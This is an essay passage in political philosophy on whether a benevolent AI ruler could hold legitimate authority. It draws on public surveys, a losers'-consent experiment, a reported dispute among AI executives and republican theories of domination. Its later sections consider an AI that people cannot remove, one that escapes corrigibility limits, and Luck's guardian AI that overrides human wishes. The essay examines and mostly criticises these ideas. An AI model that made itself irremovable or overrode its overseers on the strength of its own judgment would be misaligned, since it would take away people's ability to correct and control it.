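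The 3.7 percent therefore includes only people whose first choice is rule by AI. It leaves out anyone who would rather decide for herself but could accept an AI deciding. Few people wanted a human to decide for them either, although elected representatives do that and most voters put up with it. Of the 12.1 percent who wanted somebody else to decide, nearly a third picked the AI. The answers therefore show that people dislike handing over decisions, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people would regard an AI ruler as legitimate.

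Two other questions from the ninth round are more useful because the organizers told people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8 percent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 percent said it should never set a criminal sentence. About 34 percent therefore did not rule out an AI lawmaker, close to the 36.6 percent who thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives. These may not be the same people, and some may have been unsure. In 2025, 28 percent agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Comparing 37 percent with 3.7 gives a tenfold gap between trust and delegation, but comparing it with 34 gives almost none. The more secure finding seems to be that about two-thirds of a fairly AI-friendly sample reject an AI lawmaker outright, however good its judgment.

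### What the refusal means for each theory

A control theorist would expect people to welcome a fair adviser but keep the decision for themselves. Much of the ninth round fits this. For decisions about spending local taxes, 47.8 percent wanted help from an AI and 28.0 percent from a human. Asked about an AI report on how a community decision would affect their household, 77.2 percent said receiving one would make them more likely to take part. Nearly half said one of the main barriers to having a say was that their view would change nothing. These people want more influence and like AI where it might help them get it.

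The survey results fit Thibaut and Walker's original theory less well. They expected people to leave the verdict to a third party in conflicts of interest like the one over how to spend local taxes, yet hardly anyone's first choice was to have someone else decide. A control theorist could reply that the survey option of "an AI deciding" didn't mention a hearing, so people may have imagined giving up process control as well as decision control.

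The refusal is a more serious problem for the relational model. If people think an AI would be fair to them and still won't accept it as a lawmaker, perceived fairness isn't enough. The model's defenders could argue that giving people control is itself a way of respecting them. At least 45 percent of every demographic group agreed with a similar explanation, that humans should decide because they are affected and the AI is not. But they could equally have agreed out of self-interest, or because the AI isn't one of us. The last reason can't be the whole explanation, since few people wanted a human to decide for them either.

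Relational theorists can also reply that a survey of people who have never lived under an AI ruler records the preference that would matter least once they did. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people choose procedures for the results they expect but later judge them by how they were treated. This may be true as psychology, but it is an uncomfortable argument for a ruler to rely on, because it dismisses people's refusal on the ground that they would get used to being overruled.

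### A chatbot that people can close

People who say they trust their chatbot are rating something they chose and can ignore, contradict or switch off. Nobody chooses a representative alone, and many people have one they voted against. The only groups that participants trusted more than chatbots were family doctors and public research institutions, whose advice people can also usually refuse. This can't be the only reason for the ratings, because faith and community leaders also mostly give advice, yet they ranked below chatbots. Still, people's trust in chatbots may depend on being able to reject them or their advice, which an AI ruler's subjects could not do.

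A chatbot also works for one person at a time. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, quoted by CleanTechnica, observed that chatbots "focus entirely on one user" while politicians often seem distant and self-interested. The woman with the long drive could ask a chatbot to help her write an objection to the fuel tax, and a patient could ask the same chatbot to help him argue for the hospital. Each could rightly say that it acted in their best interests, but an AI that had to set the tax would disappoint one of them.

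Some of the trust may come from AI agreeing with people. In the 2025 index, 44.5 percent of people said talking to an AI had made them more certain of their beliefs, while only 4.8 percent said it had made them less certain. An AI ruler would have to tell many people that they were wrong, or at least that they weren't getting what they asked for.

Only about 34 percent of respondents trusted AI companies, while 55 percent trusted chatbots. The gap is only approximate, because the organizers asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests but whether companies "do what is right." Someone who dislikes a chatbot's maker can use another company's product, but suspicion of the maker would be much harder to set aside under an AI ruler.

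A better survey would describe the same AI to three random groups, each time in a different role: an adviser, a decision-maker that voters could overrule, and a decision-maker that nobody could overrule or switch off. The drop in trust from the second role to the third would be a direct estimate of how much people's trust depends on being able to overrule the AI or switch it off.

### Losing a vote with a fixed result

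Surveys ask people to imagine a public decision, but Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, had people take part in one. They were studying "losers' consent," political scientists' term for whether people who don't get the result they wanted still accept it as legitimate. In their experiment, 181 American workers voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong priority for domestic applicants over foreign ones. After each vote, a screen reported that the majority had decided against the participant.

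A week earlier, an AI had interviewed some participants aloud for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Some participants explored an interactive map of the people interviewed, which placed each person by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. Map users had to open the profiles of three people with different views, where they could read excerpts from the interviews and listen to recordings. Of the participants, 42 had both the interview and the map, 48 had only the interview, 44 had only the map, and 47 had neither. The table shows how much each feature on its own raised people's ratings, in standard deviations, compared with having neither.

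| Rating | Map | AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| Understood how the group reached the decision | +0.77 | no reliable effect |
| Trusted the decision | +0.71 | no reliable effect |
| Willing to abide by it | +0.34 | no reliable effect |
| Felt heard | +0.29 | +0.51 |

The last two figures for the map are less certain than the rest and could be due to chance. Support for the policies hardly changed, but people were more willing to accept a decision they still disliked, which is what a respectful ruler would hope for.

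The interview did more than the map to make people feel heard, but it didn't reliably increase their trust in the decision or their willingness to abide by it. An AI ruler could easily interview every citizen for 45 minutes, but these results suggest that they might be grateful for being heard and still not consent. The map's effect on trust was also 0.53 smaller among people who had been interviewed, leaving only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so took defeat harder, much like Folger's underpaid workers. But the interview groups contained only people who had come back after a week, while the other groups were new recruits, so some of the difference may be due to who returned.

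The researchers also talked to 22 participants afterwards. Several valued the vote for its equality, and one said that "my vote counted just as much as everyone else." A participant who had not been interviewed felt that the vote lacked substance, and thought that speaking "gave meat to their vote" for those who had been. But one person who had been interviewed said that if a proposal failed, "I wouldn't feel that I was heard," which is close to what a control theorist would predict.

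Participants also wanted reasons. One who was told only what the majority wanted said "That's not a reason," and wanted to know whether the policy would be good for business. Those who never saw the map tended to find the process opaque, and one thought it was "rigged." Even people prepared to accept a loss wanted recourse, such as protesting, writing letters, amending the proposal or voting again. Participants were happy for AI to collect and summarize opinions, but not to make the final decision, especially when the stakes were high.

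The participant who suspected rigging was right. The researchers picked profiles of real people that made the crowd lean against each participant, so that the map would match the result. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. Another participant doubted the percentages until hearing a recording of his or her own interview, which was convincing evidence that the profiles were genuine but not that the count was. Fulay and colleagues had good reasons for this design, since they needed every participant to lose. But it means that the map raised trust in a decision fixed in advance, and a dishonest ruler could do the same with real citizens' voices.

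An honest AI ruler could not rely on this result either, because the participants all had a vote and were told on screen that a majority had outvoted them. Some doubted this, but those who believed it may have found losing to their equals easier to bear than an imposed rule. It is unknown how much the stories and recordings would have helped if participants had been told that an AI made the decision.

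### The argument among AI companies

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies began to argue publicly about who should decide. The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described discussions inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. People familiar with the discussions said some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. They reason that once an AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone else, refusing to let it take over becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare handing over authority to giving up driving once autonomous cars are safer.

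Mills linked this view to past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. She also quoted him as saying that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

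Rival executives took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea," according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Altman's colleague Dean Ball told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

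Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ..." He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it do tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thought clearly desirable in many cases. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), also quotes him accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products." Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’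 free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its story.

None of the executives in the dispute defended a ruler that people could not remove. Amodei's condition seems to exclude one, since voters can overrule an AI that is subject to democratic processes. The opinion attributed to some of his employees comes closer, but it was reported secondhand, and the authority they have in mind might be revocable. The case for a handover, as Mills reports it, also rests entirely on results, and nobody in it claims that an AI would deserve authority because it treated people with respect. Participants in the ninth Global Dialogue had already considered a version of the argument from results, and most still said never when told to assume that the AI was more accurate.

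Their answers don't follow Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task, either. Sentencing one offender looks more like a task than making rules for everybody, yet slightly more people wanted to keep AI out of sentencing. The distinction may also be hard to maintain in practice. Forecasting the revenue from a fuel tax, estimating what it will cost commuters, drafting the law and recommending a rate are all tasks. If ministers gave an AI all four and always took its recommendation, they could still overrule it, but the woman with the long drive might reasonably wonder whether they ever would.

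## The kind master, and whether felt legitimacy is enough

Suppose the people who reject an AI lawmaker in surveys lived under a respectful one for some years. They came to trust it and feel obliged to obey it, and they said so without fear. The ruler would then have perceived legitimacy, but it might still have no right to rule, because believing that someone has a right does not give them one.

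The woman with the long drive asks whether the ruler has the right to tax her fuel. Even if she learned that all her neighbors accepted the ruler, she could still conclude that they were wrong. If belief were enough to give a ruler the right to rule, a ruler could also acquire that right by persuading people that it already had it.

A good ruler can also fail to win acceptance. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis.

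Acceptance is better evidence of consent when people could have refused. Voters who reelect a government could have dismissed it, but the AI ruler's subjects cannot dismiss their ruler. A survey that found them contented therefore would not show whether they had consented to its rule or merely got used to it.

### Free by permission

The classic argument that kindness is not enough comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to any modern party. The Romans contrasted the free person with the slave, who depended on a master's will. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that they thought a slave was unfree no matter how much latitude the master allowed. A kind master may let a slave travel, choose his work and say what he likes. Nobody interferes with him, but he does all this by permission, which the master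 can withdraw at any time.

Philip Pettit has done more than any other philosopher to revive this tradition. He defines interfering with someone's choice as removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates someone if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. An employer who can fire a worker for her political opinions dominates her even if he lets her speak freely.

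Freedom in this sense requires that people be secure enough in life's important choices to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, which Pettit calls the eyeball test. It doesn't require complete protection from other people.

A person can lack this freedom without knowing it. If she discovers that another agent once had such power over her, she learns that she was unfree then, however free she felt. Surveys that find subjects contented therefore can't show that they are free. The master's kindness doesn't free the slave either. It makes interference less likely but leaves the master's power intact, and Pettit thinks people have reason to object to being under that power even if it is unlikely to be used.

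*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies the argument to superintelligent AI. Sparrow starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that if we are lucky, the machines might keep us as pets, and replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. The AI could ask people what they want and listen to their answers, but Sparrow thinks this would not be enough. He argues that power is compatible with freedom only if people can stop its use when the reasons given for it don't convince them, and that their ultimate check on a government is the ability to overthrow it.

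Respect itself can depend on a master's will. The AI ruler answers the woman's letters and takes an interest in her commute because it chooses to, and if it stopped, she could not make it start again. According to the relational model, she takes respect as a sign that she is a full member of the group. But a full member can normally insist on respect, for instance by reporting a rude official to someone who can discipline him. A courteous master may speak to a slave as an equal without giving him any right to insist on that treatment. The ruler's courtesy would likewise lead the woman to think her standing was secure, when it would last only as long as the ruler wished.

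Being listened to doesn't make a person the ruler's equal. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, points out that Pettit's phrase "a voice worth hearing and an ear worth addressing" could describe a learned slave, who would still be socially inferior. It could also describe a citizen whom the ruler consults after it has made up its mind.

Critics think the republican idea of freedom demands too much. Kolodny, in the 2023 book that Pettit answers, argues that it makes domination inescapable, since enough people acting together could always overpower anyone. Pettit replies that people who might one day form a mob are not yet an agent with power over anyone. His reply seems right, and in any case the objection would not help the AI ruler, which already exists as an agent and knows what it can do.

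Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, avoids the republican idea because he thinks it conflates several concerns and that eliminating every possibility of domination is neither feasible nor desirable. He prefers to consider separately the risk of wrongful interference, equality between people, and a society's ability to shape its own life. On this view, kindness matters, because a ruler that is very unlikely to mistreat people takes little of their liberty. But such a ruler could still leave them unequal and without a collective say.

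### Whether a machine can outrank people

Other philosophers, including Thomas Christiano, Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff, have based arguments for democracy on equality rather than freedom. The versions differ, but applied to a human despot the argument runs roughly as follows. Respecting people fully means treating them as equals. If one man decides for everyone and nobody else has a say, everyone can see that the arrangement places him above the rest. However politely he speaks, he cannot treat them fully as equals while he keeps that arrangement, so he cannot fully respect them while denying them control over decisions.

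The question in the first section was whether people would take the loss of control as a slight. If this argument is right, they should when the ruler is a human despot. Pettit reports that Kolodny counts gratitude to a powerful person for using his power kindly as one way of submitting to him. Under a despot, the warm feelings that psychologists record after a fair hearing might therefore be a symptom of inferiority.

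*Democracy and Social Equality* disputes the link between having power and ranking higher, arguing from a series of cases that political inequality is at best contingently related to social inequality. If so, whether a despot's subjects are his social inferiors would depend on the society, and a courteous despot might avoid the contradiction.

Another defense of the AI ruler is that it isn't a person. Kolodny holds that only natural individuals can stand above or below one another. He allows that a state can dominate citizens but calls it "a kind of category mistake" to think that they rank below the state itself, rather than below the officials who run it. If the same is true of an AI ruler, its subjects have no superior.

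In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) develop this thought for automated systems that apply the law, such as red-light cameras. They note that a lottery gives everyone equal influence because nobody has any, and that Kolodny has written favorably of laws inherited from the dead, who can't be anyone's social superiors. They argue that a machine can't be a social superior either, and that it has no will with which to dominate people. Replacing a police officer's discretion with an automated rule could therefore make citizens both freer and more equal.

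This works well for a traffic camera but much less well for a ruler. Unlike citizens who inherit a law from the dead, the AI ruler's subjects cannot repeal anything. People may also be directing the machine. Kolodny says that the state is "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people," and if the ruler's developers still decide its aims, they rank above everyone else.

The ruler could avoid having superiors behind it only by being independent of its makers, but then it would seem to have a will of its own. Sparks and Jayaram say in a footnote that part of their argument would fail for highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will. For Pettit, an agent need only pursue goals reliably as circumstances change, guided by its picture of the world, and an AI that weighs evidence and sets taxes surely does that. Pettit holds that any agent can dominate people, whether or not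 it outranks them. So the ruler might not outrank its subjects, since it isn't human, but it could still be their master.

This defense is also in tension with the relational model, in which the ruler's courtesy shows the woman that she counts. If the ruler can hold her in regard, it is hard to see why it couldn't also look down on her. A ruler that is more like a rulebook can't look down on her, but its courtesy isn't regard either.

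Sparks and Jayaram suggest that automation might also take away citizens' ability to blame. A judge evaluates a defendant, but the defendant can also resent the judge, and a human judge can feel that resentment. They think this mutual vulnerability may be part of what makes the two equals. It is frustrating to have a complaint and nobody to blame, as when arguing with a clerk who is only following rules. The woman could criticize the fuel tax as harshly as she liked, but an AI ruler might be unable to feel guilty about it.

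### Knowing best and having the right to decide

The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority gives the ruler a better chance of being legitimate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that Raz's "service conception" treats an authority as legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons that already apply to them. The woman uses the hospitals and has reason to pay a fair share of their cost, but she can't work out that share by herself or make sure that others pay theirs. If obeying the ruler leads her to pay the right amount, the ruler does her a service and has authority over her in this matter, whether or not she voted for it or can follow its calculations.

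This is an attractive account of why anyone should obey a tax law. But people also have reasons to decide for themselves. The ruler might pick a better career for the woman than she would, but she could still have good reason to choose her own. Rost notes that communities, too, may legitimately prefer to govern themselves even when a higher authority would get better results. So the service conception might support the ruler's authority over fuel taxes without giving it a general right to rule.

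Rost adds that Raz's account applies only where people can judge the authority's record for themselves. The woman could look up how long patients wait for treatment. But a ruler that ran every hospital would leave her little to compare those waiting times with, and it could foresee which figures she would check. It might also be the only one able to tell whether waiting times are a good measure of health care. A defender can rightly answer that the ruler would be serving people well whether or not they could confirm it, but a ruler that served them badly and managed the figures might look exactly the same to them.

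The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to think that knowing better gives someone the right to give orders. A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but that doesn't entitle him to command her to eat it. Estlund's objection doesn't depend on doubting the experts' knowledge, and Rost says that Viehoff likewise rejects rule by experts without relying on such doubts. Making an AI more capable therefore wouldn't help answer the objection, because the AI would still need a basis for its authority other than expertise.

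Expertise sometimes seems to confer a right to command. A doctor who comes upon a car crash can tell bystanders what to do, and they would be wrong to ignore her. But her authority comes partly from the emergency and ends with it. If the AI ruler's authority had the same source, its defenders would have to explain why routine decisions about fuel taxes and hospital budgets count as a permanent emergency.

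*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) explains more fully what expertise leaves out. Lazar argues that people who use AI to exercise power must use it for justified ends, follow proper procedures, and be the right people to hold that power. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, health authorities hoped to trace infections through people's phones, but Google and Apple settled on a system that protected privacy and could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar thinks the right to make that decision belonged to public health authorities rather than the two companies, so he sets aside whether the companies balanced privacy and health correctly.

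The AI ruler could meet Lazar's standard for ends and much of his standard for procedure, since it could treat like cases alike and explain its decisions. But proper procedure also includes being able to dismiss those who persistently misuse power. As for who should hold power, Lazar thinks that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that its authority comes from them, and few institutions would be more pervasive than the AI ruler.

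People might try to supply that authority by voting to install the AI. Kolodny allows that if voters clearly chose a representative so that she would follow her own judgment, her doing so might count as carrying out the people's will, though he thinks real voters are very unlikely to choose anyone on that basis alone. An electorate could conceivably choose an AI for that reason. But Kolodny ties the people's will to the last election or the next one. The AI ruler would have no next election, and after fifty years most of the people who voted in the last one would be dead.

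### Courts, central banks and a Roman dictator

Many people respect courts and central banks even though voters don't control their decisions. A central bank can raise interest rates when most of the public objects without losing its right to set them. If that is acceptable, the AI ruler can't be illegitimate just because people don't vote on each of its decisions.

But others can overrule or replace central bankers. Rost describes how legislators can see whether inflation is on target, require the bank's leaders to testify, and replace them through the appointments process. Legislators can also change the bank's mandate. Each check can work when another fails, so a bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee. Courts are harder to control, but higher courts can reverse them and legislators can change many of the laws they apply. These institutions show that people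 can give up decision control and still live under a legitimate authority, but not that they can also give up the power to remove it.

An authority may also return its power voluntarily. In 458 BC, the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator during a military crisis, and he resigned after sixteen days, once it was over. But the law limited his term to six months, and the people around him expected him to step down. Rost notes that emergency powers tend to grow and persist when such pressures weaken. The AI ruler would be under no such pressure, so stepping down would be another favor granted at the master's discretion.

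### Six tests

Rost asks what would happen if an AI far more capable than any human institution took on a defined role in government. He applies six tests, which he first tries on existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission. The AI fails the first four tests in the table structurally, meaning that no way of building it would avoid these failures.

| Test | Problem | What a solution would need |
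|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't assess reasons that are beyond human understanding | New theory |
| Non-domination | The gap in ability itself gives the AI power that people can't control | New theory |
| Subsidiarity (leaving decisions to the lowest level that can make them well) | Each success creates pressure to give the AI more to decide | Better institutions |
| Resilience | So much depends on one system that its failure could be catastrophic | Better institutions |
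| Accountability | Overseers can't evaluate the AI's explanations or be sure of enforcing penalties | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | The AI may be able to escape any limit placed on it | Technical progress |

Rost traces several of these problems to the assumption, which political theory has rarely had to state, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens need to understand a government's reasons, evaluate its performance and contest its decisions. All three require them to judge the government independently, so an AI too capable for people to judge would undermine all three at once, whereas a central bank's checks can fail one at a time.

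The AI in this exercise has a limited mandate, and people can suspend or dissolve its role and must reauthorize it periodically. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. The benevolent AI ruler has good intentions too, but none of these limits. It would fail the test of corrigibility no matter what engineers achieved, because by definition nobody can remove it.

There are reasons to be cautious about the result of four failures out of six. Rost treats failing any one test as enough to rule out a proposal, though he concedes that existing institutions don't pass all six perfectly. He also considers the objection that tests drawn from democratic theory were bound to fail a machine defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligent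 AI could ever have passed them.

The result for legitimacy also depends on the AI's reasons being incomprehensible, not just hidden. Rost accepts that if better tools could make them understandable, the problem would become technical. People can also often check an answer they could never have found. Citizens who can't follow how the ruler arrived at a fuel tax may still be able to see who pays it and what it funds.

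Non-domination is harder to secure this way. Even if people understood every reason the ruler gave and agreed with nearly all of them, they would still be unable to stop the ruler when they disagreed.

### A ruler that could never go wrong

If the ruler were certain never to misuse its power, several objections would be much weaker. It would pose no risk of wrongful interference, so on Lazar's account it would take nobody's liberty in that sense. It would remain respectful, and Rost's fear of a catastrophic failure would not apply. It would also give people the service Raz describes, at least in matters they had no special reason to decide for themselves.

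Reliability does not answer Estlund's objection, since he already grants that the expert is right. It also would not give people the collective say in their own affairs that Lazar values. And it is irrelevant to the argument from equal status, which depends on whether the ruler is the kind of thing that can rank above people.

The argument from domination is harder to settle. Sparrow considers an AI that is certain never to want to harm people. He concludes that it would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, only an AI that *could not* act against their interests would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that a machine with fixed desires would be an agent. He admits that the case strains republican intuitions.

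Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give people a reason to hope that there is no God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere with anyone at will, and nobody could remove him. Luck infers that people who would welcome such a God should want the most freedom compatible with having someone who can step in when it is right to do so, rather than the most freedom possible. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that plans to attack every alien civilization that might become a rival. An AI that can never act against human interests lets the attack happen, while one that can do so prevents it. Luck thinks the second AI is better, even though it dominates people. He also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some dominating power over their children, because removing it entirely would deprive the children of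 the care and intimacy they need.

Luck's story shows that non-domination can't be the only thing that matters. But it supports a guardian that steps in to prevent an atrocity, which is a much smaller role than the AI ruler's. Someone could welcome that guardian and still object to its setting the fuel tax. The comparison with parents is similarly limited, because parents' authority ends when their children grow up. Luck himself is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

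In Luck's argument, God is also good by definition, whereas people would have to find out whether an AI was reliable. A long record of good government would be evidence, but a ruler that was waiting until nobody could resist it might have the same record.

A reliable ruler would also have to explain why it refused to let people remove it. Their power to remove it could do harm only if they were wrong to use it, as the corrupted humans in Luck's story presumably would be if their AI stood in the way of the attack. A ruler that made itself irremovable to prevent that mistake would be relying on its better judgment to settle who should rule. It might be right that people would be worse off without it, but Estlund's objection is that being right would not give it the authority to rule.
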